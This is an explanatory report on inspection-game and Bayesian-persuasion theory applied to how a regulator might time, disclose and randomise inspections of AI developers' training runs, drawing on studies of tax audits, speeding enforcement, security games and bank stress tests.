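In Maschler's 1966 model of inspector leadership, the other side has a series of chances to cheat, and the inspector has too few inspections to cover them all. The inspector commits to a "roulette wheel" that decides each time whether to inspect. The inspection probabilities are essentially the same as in the game without commitment, but the other side obeys until the inspections run out.

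Von Stengel extends this to an inspectee that may cheat several times, with a different reward each time. An inspection in this model always finds a violation made at that moment, and the game ends when it does. The penalty is *b* times the reward the inspectee was trying to obtain. With *n* occasions and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

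where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of the terms C(*n*, *i*) *b*<sup>*m*−*i*</sup> for *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. The number of violations so far does not appear in the formula. An inspector can therefore follow the rule without knowing what happened on the occasions it skipped, which it usually has no way of finding out.

In the invented example, detection is perfect and *b* = 180/20 = 9. If the developer plans three runs and the regulator has one inspection, the formula gives a probability of 1/12 for inspecting the first run. If the inspection is still unused, the probability is 1/11 for the second run and 1 for the third. Overall, the inspection falls on the first, second and third runs with probabilities of 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12. The regulator usually saves it for the last run because the developer can violate without risk once it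 has seen the only inspection. Even so, the expected number of violations over the three runs is 0.25, all of them after the inspection.

In this three-run game, how much the regulator gains by committing depends on how bad a detected violation is for it. If a detected violation is half as bad as an undetected one, commitment reduces the regulator's expected loss to about a fifth of what it would be without commitment.

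A rule that gives every run the same independent chance of inspection avoids the problem at the end, because an inspection today doesn't change the risk of one tomorrow. Von Stengel mentions such a fixed overall frequency as a possible extension. The drawback is that the workload varies. With 40 runs a year and a rate of 12.5%, a regulator would expect five inspections but might have to carry out eight or nine in some years. If it had staff for only five, developers could count the inspections and know when it had none left.

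### If the regulator does not know what developers gain

The threshold depends on *g*, which the regulator has to estimate. Inspecting too often costs little in the example, so the regulator can set the rate well above the estimated threshold. A rate of 25% deters any developer whose gain is at most 45, more than twice the assumed gain of 20.

Some developers may gain much more from a violation than others. Suppose 90% of runs belong to developers that would gain 20 from a violation, 9% to developers that would gain 40, and 1% to developers that would gain 400. Their thresholds are 12.5%, 22.7% and 86.2%, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The best single rate is just over 22.7%, at which the regulator loses about 1.27 per run, mostly from violations by the last group. Deterring everyone would take a rate of 86.2%, and the regulator would lose 1.72 per run.

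Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a similar result for people who differ in how much they lose when caught. The best uniform audit deters some of them but not the rest, so remaining violations do not show that the audit rule has failed. That conclusion holds only if each remaining violation does limited harm. If the 1% were likely to include a catastrophe, the harm figure of 100 would be far too low for them, and inspecting every run would be cheap by comparison.

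A developer that would gain more than 720 from a violation would violate even if inspectors came to every run, because inspectors miss a fifth of violations. Announcing an inspection rate, however high, will not deter such a developer. The regulator needs better detection or a larger penalty.

The regulator could try to use its own audits to learn the gains. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure how much a firm loses in total, compared with one that knew the gains from the start. Over *T* rounds this loss grows roughly as √*T* if gains vary smoothly across people, and as *T*<sup>2/3</sup> if many people share the same gain. A lender with thousands of applicants can learn this way, but a regulator that sees a few dozen frontier runs a year will learn slowly. It would also have to try some rates that are too low, and it would discover that each was too low only when a developer committed a violation.

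### If developers are racing each other

A developer may have more reason to violate if it expects its rivals to do so. Suppose that a developer's payoff from complying is −40 when its rival violates and gets ahead, and that the other payoffs stay the same. At an inspection rate of 20%, the expected payoff from violating is −12. A developer will then comply if it expects its rival to comply, because 0 is better than −12, and violate if it expects its rival to violate, because −12 is better than −40. Both developers complying and both violating are therefore equilibria, and the announced rate does not determine which one occurs.

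To rule out the bad equilibrium, the regulator must inspect more than 37.5% of runs, three times the original threshold. It then loses about 0.75 per run, still much less than the 2.5 it loses without commitment. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* designs audits for the worst equilibrium from the outset. However, its finding that an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audits to the overall pattern of claims does not apply here, because it assumes that each claimant is too small to affect the pattern. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each can affect it a great deal.

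A regulator also cannot rely on the general theorem in a race, because a regulator and two competing developers make three players, and von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more. Commitment can still help, as it does with these numbers, but someone has to show this in each case. If developers' choices do not affect one another, each faces the regulator in a separate two-player game and the theorem applies.

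*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) simulates 50 AI companies racing to market and 50 private auditors. An unsafe company develops faster but risks a disaster, and an auditor that catches it slows it down. Only high-quality auditors can detect unsafe work. The government can't tell which auditors are high-quality, but companies see an auditor's quality before deciding how safe to be, which makes the auditor the leader.

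Bova and colleagues find that paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies prevents a lasting market for audits from forming. Once companies respond to good auditors by behaving safely, those auditors have nothing to catch and can't recover their higher costs. An uncommitted regulator has the same difficulty, since its success removes its reason to inspect. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors whatever they find, unless evidence emerges that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. In the simulation this encourages good auditing, but it can slow companies unnecessarily when the risks are low. The benefits are also weaker when about 10 companies dominate the market, which is closer to frontier AI than a market of 50 equal competitors.

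### If developers do not weigh expected gains

The threshold formula assumes that a 10% chance of losing 180 deters as much as a certain loss of 18. A cautious company may comply at a lower inspection rate, but a company that can lose no more than it owns may need a much higher one. If its assets are worth only 60, the rest of the penalty has no effect on it, and its threshold rises from 12.5% to 31.25%.

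If the most a developer can lose is less than 5, even inspecting every run will not deter it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) reports a similar limit for companies that run AI models for clients and forfeit a deposit if audits show that they cheated. If the deposit is small enough, no constant audit rate deters them. A rate that responds to earlier warning signs can still deter them, because a company that cheats now also faces closer scrutiny later. A regulator could also commit to such a rule, as long as it publishes how past results will change the rate.

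Companies might also copy whatever seems to work for others. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulate citizens and inspectors who sometimes imitate a more successful peer instead of calculating. In their simulations, high penalties suppress crime even though the inspectors make no commitment. The penalty paradox therefore depends on both sides calculating their best responses. Very light penalties also suppress crime, and intermediate ones are the most dangerous.

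In the model, when inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, the result depends on how common crime is at the start and not on the size of the penalty. If crime starts below the level that makes inspecting worthwhile, everyone eventually turns to crime. While crime is rare, inspectors who skip inspections do better than those who carry them out, so the others copy them until nobody is inspecting. A committed inspectorate would keep inspecting even while crime was rare. It is unclear how far the model applies to AI developers, which are few and can hire lawyers to work out their best choice rather than copy others.

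A regulator can't deter accidental breaches. If 1% of runs break the rule by mistake, a regulator that inspects 12.5% of runs will miss nine out of ten of these breaches. The missed breaches will cause average harm of 0.9 per run, more than three times what the regulator spends on inspections. Inspecting more runs isn't worthwhile, because at that breach rate an inspection costs 2 and prevents average harm of only 0.8. Cheap checks that developers can run themselves would probably do more to prevent such mistakes.

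## How much of its plan should the regulator reveal?

In the invented example, a committed regulator can deter every violation by inspecting just over 12.5% of runs. Suppose it has enough staff to inspect only 10%. It commits to that rate and randomly selects the runs it will inspect before any run starts. It could then announce only the rate, publish the list of selected runs, or send each developer a message that reveals part of the plan.

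If the regulator announces only the rate, a developer expects a 10% chance of inspection on every run. Violating is worth 20 − 160 × 0.1 = 4, so the developer violates on all of them. If the regulator publishes the list of runs it will inspect, the developer complies on those 10% and violates on the other 90%.

A partly informative message deters far more violations. Suppose the regulator plans to inspect 100 of 1,000 runs. It warns the developers of all 100, and warns the developer of each other run with probability 7/9, which adds about 700 warnings. Developers know this policy. A developer that receives a warning therefore faces a 12.5% chance of inspection (100 of 800 warned runs), which is just enough to make it comply. A developer that receives no warning knows it won't be inspected, and violates. The policy deters violations on about 80% of runs, although the regulator inspects only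 10%.

The table compares the three disclosures and also includes a regulator that can inspect 15% of runs. The losses are averages per run and count the cost of inspections.

| What the regulator reveals | Inspects 10% of runs | Inspects 15% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rate | Deters 0%, loses 92.2 | Deters 100%, loses 0.3 |
| The full list | Deters 10%, loses 90.2 | Deters 15%, loses 85.3 |
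| The best message policy | Deters 80%, loses 20.2 | Deters 100%, loses 0.3 |

Announcing a 15% inspection rate is enough to deter every developer, so the regulator does best to reveal nothing more. If it published the list of runs it planned to inspect, developers would no longer be deterred on the other 85%.

Developers would prefer to see the list. When the regulator can inspect 10% of runs, a developer gains 18 per run on average if it sees the list and 4 if it knows only the rate. The developer also gains 4 under the message policy, so the regulator does much better with that policy than by revealing only the rate, and the developer is no worse off.

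### Why a partly informative message works

The general theory comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). Its leading example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge therefore acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always finds the truth.

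The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less exact investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The prosecutor must report the result honestly. A result that points to guilt leaves the judge exactly 50% sure that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The judge isn't fooled, because Bayes' rule requires the judge's average belief after the message to equal the prior. A message policy that raises the belief in some cases must therefore lower it in others. In the inspection example, 80% of runs lead to a belief of 12.5% and 20% to a belief of zero, which averages to the true rate of 10%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so some message policy can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior.

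They also show how to find the best policy from a graph. The horizontal axis shows the developer's belief that inspectors will come, and the vertical axis shows the share of violations deterred. The graph is flat at 0% until the belief reaches 12.5%, then jumps to 100% and stays there. The next step is to draw the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. A concave curve never bends upwards, so this one looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. It rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% as the belief goes from zero to 12.5%, then stays flat.

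The height of this curve at the prior belief is the most that any message policy can achieve. At a prior of 10% the height is 10/12.5, or 80%. A regulator that could inspect only 5% of runs could deter 40%. The two ends of the sloping line, zero and 12.5%, are the beliefs that the messages should produce. At a prior of 15% the curve and the graph have the same height, so messages can't help.

More generally, if the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, the sender should reveal nothing. If the function is convex (bends upwards throughout), the sender should reveal everything. If it is neither, partial disclosure can be best.

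The best policy leaves no margin for error. A developer that receives a warning is indifferent between complying and violating, so if the true threshold were 13% instead of 12.5%, the warnings would deter nobody. The regulator can make each warning more persuasive by sending fewer.

| Chance of a warning for a run that inspectors will not visit | Chance of inspection after a warning | Share of runs deterred |
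|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same as publishing the list) | 100% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 18.2% | 55% |
| 3/4 | 12.9% | 77.5% |
| 7/9 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 1 (the same as announcing only the rate) | 10% | 0% |

If the regulator warns half of the runs it does not plan to inspect, the warning would deter any developer that gains up to about 30 from a violation, instead of 20. A regulator that is unsure how much developers gain should accept less deterrence overall in return for this margin of error.

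The regulator must also be bound by its policy on what to tell developers, since it would always be tempted to send one more warning. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes a case in which a weak defender would gain by copying a strong one's signal, so the best signals stop working unless the defender is bound by its policy.

### Parking, speeding and crackdowns

*How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) applies the theory to enforcement. In its example, a driver parks illegally if the chance of a fine is below one-third, and a city has enough inspectors to make it one-quarter. The city deters nobody if it says nothing, and a quarter of drivers if it shows them where the inspectors are. The best policy uses two messages, which the city could put on street signs or in an app. The city says that the chance of a fine is "high" wherever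 an inspector is nearby and in two-thirds of other cases, and "as usual" in the rest. This deters three-quarters of drivers. The remaining quarter see "as usual" and park illegally, because they can infer that no inspector is nearby.

In their general model, which has many neighbourhoods and a number of inspectors that varies daily, two messages are not always enough. In one example, two messages do no better than none, while telling drivers the exact number of inspectors cuts the harm by an eighth. A regulator whose staff also had other urgent work might be in a similar position.

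Messages help only if enforcement has to reach a critical level before it has much effect. This is true in the inspection example because every developer has the same threshold. Suppose instead that developers' thresholds were spread evenly between zero and 25%. Announcing a rate of 10% would then deter 40% of them, and no message policy could deter more. Publishing the list would deter only 10%.

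Hernández and Neeman think a critical level is common because most people's thresholds probably lie near the middle of the range, but they admit there is little direct evidence. They cite a 1974 experiment in Kansas City, where doubling police patrols had almost no measurable effect on street crime, and a later one in Minneapolis, where doubling patrols at crime hot spots cut total crime by 6% to 13%. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to different inspection rates, so a regulator would have to guess whether messages would help.

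Lazear had asked a simpler question some years earlier, which was whether to announce where monitoring will fall at all. In Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, *G* police officers can each watch one of *Z* miles of road. A driver gains *V* per mile from speeding and pays a fine of *K* if caught. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers speed everywhere when *KG*/*Z* is less than *V*, and nowhere when it is more. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on *G* miles only, provided that the fine exceeds the gain. The police should therefore announce their locations when

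*KG*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

and keep them secret when *KG*/*Z* is greater than *V*. In the inspection example, *V* is 20, and an inspection costs a violator 160 on average, which takes the place of *K*. With inspectors for 10% of runs, the left side is 16, so publishing the list is better than announcing only the rate. With inspectors for 15%, it is 24, and the list should stay secret.

Lazear also noticed a conflict for tax authorities with few auditors. Announcing which items they will check makes more people honest, but secrecy brings in more money, because everyone then cheats and those who are caught pay fines. A regulator that kept its fines would have the same reason to keep its inspection plan secret. If the developer's whole loss of 180 were a fine, a regulator that could inspect 10% of runs would collect 14.4 per run by announcing only the rate, but nothing under the best message policy.

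Police can also announce a wider area than they can fully cover. On the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol told television stations that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. A regulator could similarly pick 80% of training runs by lot, announce that it will inspect one in eight of them, and leave the other 20% alone.

This produces the same beliefs as the two-message policy, but the regulator can draw the runs to inspect after it has sent the warnings, so there is no list to leak before then. The warning can also be a plain statement that the run belongs to a group with a one in eight chance of inspection.

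*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) explains why such a division can reduce crime even when the groups are arbitrary. Suppose there are 100 people, half with brown eyes and half with blue. Half of each group would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police check people at random, 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only 25 do. The police never need more than two groups because, as in the theory of persuasion, the best result lies on a straight line between two points of a curve.

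Eeckhout and colleagues tested the idea with police records of 6.5 million vehicles from 2000 to 2003 in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police announced some radar checks in advance. A driver's chance of passing a working radar was 20% to 30% on a road with an announcement and at most 3% on a road without one. After adjusting for traffic, visibility and the day of the week, they found that announcements reduced speeding by 8% to 19% on the two main highways and by 2% to 4% on a smaller one. Speeding did not fall on other roads on the same days, so the announcements did not make drivers more careful everywhere.

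The results support the claim that people respond to announcements about where enforcement will fall, but suggest that real responses are much less sharp than in the example. On one highway, an announcement raised the chance of monitoring from about 1% to 20%, yet at least four in five speeders kept speeding. A company that stands to lose a lot of money may calculate more carefully than a driver, but a regulator should not count on 80% deterrence.

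Evidence about tax audits is also mixed. Hernández and Neeman cite experimental work by Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992), which found that audits deterred little when the audit rate and the penalty were as low as they are in reality. They also cite a 2011 study by Kleven and colleagues, in which letters threatening an audit had a large effect on taxpayers. Both findings fit the idea of a critical level. Neither study tests whether people would keep responding to a long series of warnings if no audit followed seven out of eight of them.

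### Warnings in security and audit games

Computer scientists have studied how defenders can use similar warnings against attackers. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, by Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, gives an example in which nine air marshals protect 20 flights. If the attacked flight is unprotected, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If it is protected, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Each flight has a 45% chance of having a marshal, so the attacker expects to gain 0.1 and attacks. The defender loses 0.65 on average, although one more marshal would have prevented the attack.

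If the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one and on nine in eleven of the flights that don't, an attacker who hears the announcement thinks a marshal is as likely to be on board as not, and gives up. One flight in ten has no announcement, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.2. The attacker still gains 0.1 on average, just as the developer in the inspection example still gains 4.

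Warnings help the defender because both sides want to avoid some of the same outcomes. When a marshal catches an attacker, the attacker loses as much as the defender gains, but a successful attack hurts the defender twice as much as it helps the attacker. Xu and colleagues prove that warnings bring no benefit in a zero-sum game. In the inspection example, the regulator loses 100 from a violation and the developer gains only 20, so warnings could help substantially.

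Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied a case closer to regulation, in which hospital staff look at patients' records without a good reason. A computer flags far more suspicious requests than auditors can examine. It can respond to a request with a pop-up saying that the hospital may investigate, and the user can then continue or stop. As in a crackdown, the hospital sends the warning before its auditors decide which cases to examine.

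The best warning policy is provably never worse for the auditor than giving no warnings. It was substantially better in tests on more than 10 million real record requests from a medical centre, with over 26,000 alerts, but the benefit depends on the payoffs that the researchers assigned to auditors and attackers.

Warnings also harm some honest users, who will see the pop-up and give up on a record they need. Yan and colleagues count this as a loss to the auditor, and show that it should warn only about the type of request that is most attractive to an attacker. An honest developer might likewise respond to a warning by delaying a run or paying lawyers to check it again. Under the best message policy, 80% of runs would carry such a warning, and no inspector would come after seven out of eight of those warnings. If each warning did much harm to an honest developer, the regulator would have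 to weigh that harm against the violations that warnings prevent.

### The runs that get no warning

The main objection to a message policy is that one developer in five learns that it can break the rule without risk. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that, under the sender's best policy, a receiver who does what the sender least wants is certain that this is the right choice. A regulator that sends warnings in the most effective way must therefore leave any developer that gets no warning certain that it can safely break the rule. That may be tolerable for parking, but it is hard to defend where a single violation could be catastrophic.

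One reply is that announcing only the rate is worse if the regulator cannot inspect more than 10% of runs. Across 1,000 runs, announcing only the rate leads to 1,000 violations, of which inspectors catch 80, while the message policy leads to 200, of which they catch none. If each undetected violation has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 60% when the regulator announces only the rate and 18% when it sends warnings, which is considerably lower but still unacceptable.

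The regulator could inspect 5% of the runs that receive no warning, so that violations in those runs still carry some risk. That would leave fewer inspections to back up its warnings, and it could deter only 67% of runs instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 runs, this would mean 133 more violations, and the inspectors would catch about 13. In the example, the change does more harm than good, although nobody could still accuse the regulator of promising a developer that it can commit a violation without being inspected.

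A better reply is that the regulator can choose which runs get no warning. One inspection can deter violations on eight runs, so 100 inspections can protect any 800 runs out of 1,000, and the regulator can include all the most dangerous ones. Hernández and Neeman treat the choice between neighbourhoods the same way. It is like packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items for the space they take up.

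Dangerous runs may require a larger share of the inspections. Suppose a violation on any of 50 dangerous runs would gain the developer 400, so that deterring it takes an inspection rate of 86.2%. Protecting these runs would use about 43 of the 100 inspections, and the regulator could deter violations on only about 455 of the others. Sampling is a poor choice anyway where a single breach would be intolerable, so the regulator should inspect every such run and use warnings only for the rest.

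Developers may also be able to move a violation from one run to another. The theory of crackdowns assumes that people can't switch groups, such as groups defined by eye colour. But a developer that wants to use undeclared data may need only one run to do it. If it plans ten runs and each has a 20% chance of getting no warning, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be safe to use. The regulator could prevent this by giving all of a developer's runs the same message for a year, but one developer in five would then know it was free to break the rule all year.

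A developer could also keep cancelling and re-registering a run until it gets no warning. Yan and colleagues discuss the same trick with hospital records. They point out that stopping after a warning gives the auditor information about the user, and that the auditor can set aside a small part of its budget to investigate repeated attempts. A regulator could keep the original warning in force when a developer registers a similar run again. With only a few dozen large runs a year, it should be able to spot most such attempts.

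The regulator could avoid most of these problems by inspecting slightly more runs. Raising the inspection rate from 10% to just over 12.5% would cost about 0.05 more per run and prevent the average harm of 20 per run that remains under the message policy. The regulator could also keep the rate just above 10% and detect every violation in the runs it inspects, or raise the developer's loss on detection from 180 to 230. A message policy is mainly useful while a regulator waits for the money, methods or legal powers to make one of these changes.

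### Should the regulator publish what inspectors look for?

A regulator can publish its checklist of what inspectors look for while keeping secret which runs they will inspect. Suppose a developer could break a rule in two ways, and an inspection would detect one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. If the developer knows these probabilities, it chooses the method that is harder to detect, and the regulator must inspect 25% of runs to deter it. If the developer can't tell the two methods apart, it expects a detection probability of 0.6, and inspecting 16.7% of runs is enough. Keeping the checklist secret therefore reduces the number of inspections needed by a third, but if the checklist leaks, the lower inspection rate won't deter developers who have read it.

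This is the problem of teaching to the test, which Lazear analyzed with the same formula he used for speeding. A school should keep exam questions secret if that would make pupils study the whole subject, but reveal what will be tested if they would otherwise give up, so that they at least learn that material. He concluded that tests should be more predictable for pupils who find learning harder. By analogy, a regulator might give a small developer with few lawyers a short list of what inspectors will check, but not tell a large laboratory what they will check.

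Bank regulators have argued for years about how much of their stress tests to reveal. In a stress test, a regulator uses a model to estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and may restrict the bank if the loss is too large. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2016 that publishing the full models would let banks take risks that the test measures badly. Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail without knowing why.

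In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) model a bank that knows how risky an investment is and a regulator that has only a rough estimate. If the regulator reveals an estimate that would pass the test, the bank invests even when it knows the investment is bad for society. Keeping the estimate secret makes the bank avoid some good investments for fear of failing. In the model, secrecy is always better than full disclosure when the regulator can also choose the pass mark, because an easier test removes the bank's excessive caution.

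Partial disclosure can be better still. The regulator might tell the bank only whether its estimate is above or below a certain level, which helps most when the bank is very keen to take risks. But if banks differ greatly and the regulator must use the same pass mark for all of them, full disclosure can work better than secrecy. This matters for AI because a small company and a large laboratory may have to follow the same rule.

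Bank supervisors rely on information from banks, just as inspectors of training runs rely on developers' records. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, studies banks that can skew their reports and concludes that the regulator should publish its model if wrongly passing a bad bank is about as harmful as wrongly failing a good one, and keep it secret if one mistake is much worse than the other. A missed violation in a dangerous training run would probably be far worse than a false alarm, which favours keeping detection methods secret.

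The Federal Reserve has nevertheless moved towards openness. On 30 September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to seek public comment each year on its stress-test scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michael Barr, who voted against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests (凤凰网, 2026, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). It is too early to know whether he is right, because the rules have only just been adopted.

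Some of what regulators call gaming is compliance. Guynn, in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, asks whether a driver who goes 74.9 where the limit is 75 is gaming the rule or complying with it. A developer that stays just under a published cap on compute is in the same position. If the regulator dislikes the result, it should lower the cap. The stronger argument for secrecy is that developers could exceed the cap and use what they know about the inspectors' methods to hide it.

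Clear rules can lead companies to behave worse, at least in simulation. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn from experience and copy profitable rivals. When the rules were vague, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit. When the rules were precise enough for a computer to read, that share rose to 41.1%, outright violations became more common, and average harm to consumers rose by about 15%.

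He then gave the regulator two defences without increasing the average number of audits. One made the audits less predictable, and the other triggered a review when there were signs of actual harm. Together they reduced harm almost to its level under vague rules. Removing the first defence made little difference, but removing the second undid nearly all of the improvement. The firms and their payoffs are invented, so the simulation shows only that such behaviour is possible. For training runs, the equivalent of the second defence would be to test the finished model for signs of a breach as well as checking the developer's records.

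A regulator could reasonably publish the rule, the inspection rate and the kinds of records developers must keep, since honest developers need all three to comply. It has good reason to keep secret which records inspectors will sample and exactly how they detect concealment. It should also vary its detection methods, because a developer learns something about them each time inspectors visit.

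## When during a training run should inspections come?

Even a high inspection rate will not deter a developer that can work out when inspectors will stay away and has time to break a rule and remove the evidence before the next possible visit.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an inspection comes on a given day if it has not already come. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and the regulator promises exactly one visit, on a day chosen at random. The hazard is 1 in 90 on the first day. If nobody has come before day 46, it is 1 in 45 that day, and if nobody has come before the last day, the visit is certain. After the visit, the hazard falls to zero and the developer can do as it likes for the rest of the run.

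With a constant hazard, the regulator decides at random each day whether to inspect, with the same probability whether or not inspectors have already visited. The developer therefore can't use past visits, or their absence, to predict tomorrow's inspection or pick a safer day.

### How long does the evidence last?

In the invented example, the developer can pick any one of the 90 days for its violation. It complies if the chance of an inspection that could find the violation is at least 12.5%.

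If the evidence lasts to the end of the run, whichever day the developer picked, the regulator can wait until the last day and then inspect with a probability of 12.5%. That averages 0.125 inspections per run, at a cost of 0.25.

Now suppose the evidence disappears after 10 days, perhaps because the developer's servers overwrite their logs. Only an inspection within those 10 days can find it, so the chance of an inspection must be at least 12.5% in every 10-day stretch. With a constant hazard of *h* a day, the chance of no inspection for 10 days is (1 − *h*)<sup>10</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.875 gives a hazard of about 1.3% a day, or 1.2 expected inspections per run, more than nine times as many as before.

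| How long evidence lasts | Hazard per day | Expected inspections in 90 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of the run | One draw on the last day | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 30 days | 0.44% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 days | 1.3% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 days | 4.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1 day | 12.5% | 11.25 | 22.5 |

When evidence of a violation fades, the regulator also has to keep making random draws for inspections for a few days after the run ends. Otherwise, a developer could break the rules in the last days of training without being caught.

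Promising exactly one visit costs nearly as much as a constant hazard of 1.3% and is much less effective. If a developer breaks the rule on the first day, the chance of a visit before the evidence disappears is only 10 in 90, which is below the threshold.

A regulator could slightly reduce the average number of inspections, to 1.125 per run, by making a draw only on every tenth day, with a 12.5% chance of inspecting each time. But if the evidence lasted nine days instead of the expected ten, a developer could break the rule on day 11 and the evidence would be gone by the next draw, on day 20. Under the constant hazard, the same mistake would lower the chance of a timely inspection only from 12.5% to 11.3%, and the regulator could correct it by inspecting slightly more often.

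Requiring the developer to keep records is a cheaper answer. If it must keep its records and give the regulator hashes of them as the run proceeds, it can't shorten the life of the evidence. The regulator can then announce the inspection date months ahead, as long as nobody knows which runs it will pick until it has the hashes. In the example, a rule that preserves evidence to the end of the run, when it would otherwise last 10 days, saves about 2.1 per run in inspections, so the rule is worth having if storage costs less than that.

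Relying on records to inspect late has two limits. Some breaches, such as letting the wrong person into the server room, leave little record. And a late inspection prevents harm only if the developer still controls the model, so a regulator that relies on records should read them before the developer releases it.

### Inspecting to deter and inspecting to learn

A regulator may also want to use inspections to gather information, apart from any effect on behaviour. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, show that these two purposes call for different timing. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The public can't see quality, so the firm's earnings depend on its reputation. Inspections reveal the true quality to everyone, and the regulator commits to their timing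 in advance.

If the regulator cares only about keeping the firm working, the policy that requires the fewest inspections on average is a constant hazard, meaning that an inspection is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The firm makes an effort today only if the next inspection is likely to come before the effect of that effort has worn off. Under a fixed schedule, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, so the gaps must be short enough to keep the firm working then. But short gaps make the incentive stronger than necessary just before the next inspection. A constant hazard avoids this excess because it keeps the incentive just strong enough at all times.

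Let *r* be the firm's interest rate and λ the speed at which quality changes. For the firm to keep working, the average value of *e*<sup>−(*r*+λ)*T*</sup>, where *T* is the time to the next inspection, must never fall below some level *q* that depends on how costly the effort is. (This *q* is not the inspection rate.) The lowest constant hazard that achieves this is

(*r* + λ) × *q* / (1 − *q*)

and the longest fixed gap between inspections that achieves it is ln(1/*q*) / (*r* + λ).

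The same formulas apply to the 90-day run if evidence fades at random. Suppose the evidence has a 10% chance of disappearing each day, and so lasts about 10 days on average, and ignore interest. A violator must face a 12.5% chance that inspectors arrive before the evidence disappears. Random inspections achieve this with a constant chance of inspection of about 1.4% a day, or an average of 1.3 inspections per run. On a fixed schedule, inspectors would have to come every 21 days, or more than four times per run.

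If the regulator wants only information, a fixed schedule is best. Right after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from a second visit the next day. Its uncertainty then grows at a known rate, so it can predict the date when another inspection will be worth the cost.

A regulator that wants both to learn about a firm and to keep it working does best with one of two policies. The first is to inspect on a fixed schedule, often enough to keep the firm working. The second is to leave each firm alone for a set time after an inspection, then inspect some firms at once and put the rest on a list. The regulator picks firms from the list at random, and a firm's chance of being inspected at any moment stays the same however long it has been on the list. In this model, fixed schedules tend to be better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator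 then inspects often for its own information, which gives the firm enough reason to work. Random visits are better when effort is expensive for the firm.

Varas and colleagues model firms that care about reputation and leave out fines. They expect direct financial incentives would favour scheduled inspections, because a firm that already has good reason to behave needs less threat of a surprise inspection. A regulator that can impose heavy fines might therefore need random timing less than the basic model implies.

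### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The timing of inspections can matter even when evidence never fades. Economists have modelled a project that ends in either a public breakthrough or a public breakdown. The agent carrying out the project can work, which brings a breakthrough sooner, or shirk, which makes a breakdown more likely. The principal pays for inspections, which reveal any past shirking, and ends the project if they find any. The aim is to keep the agent working at the lowest cost.

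In this model, predictable inspections are best when the agent's main task is to achieve a breakthrough, as at a start-up, while random inspections are best when the main task is to prevent a breakdown, as at a bank managing its risks.

The reason is how much each side cares about a distant inspection. An inspection 50 days away threatens a shirker only if the project is still going by then. If the shirker expects the project to end soon, it gives that date little weight and is in effect impatient. The principal likewise weighs the inspection's cost by the chance that the project lasts that long, but it calculates that chance assuming that the agent works.

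An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. One inspection is fixed for day 50, and another comes on day 10 or day 90 with equal chance. If the project ends at a rate of 1% a day, the fixed inspection has a 61% chance of taking place and the random one has a 66% chance. At a rate of 4% a day, the chances are 14% and 35%. Spreading out the dates hardly changes the chance of an inspection for someone who expects a long project, but more than doubles it for someone who expects a short one.

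If shirking causes breakdowns, the project might end at a rate of 4% a day when the agent shirks and 1% a day when it works. Random timing then more than doubles the threat to a shirker and raises the principal's expected cost by only 8%. If work brings breakthroughs, the rates are reversed, with the project ending at 1% a day when the agent shirks and 4% a day when it works. In that case, random timing more than doubles the principal's expected cost and raises the threat by only 8%.

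Two possible dates would not be enough in practice, because an agent that got past day 10 without a visit would know that nobody was coming until day 90. The best random policy avoids this by using a constant hazard, which means that if no inspection has happened yet, the chance of one the next day is always the same.

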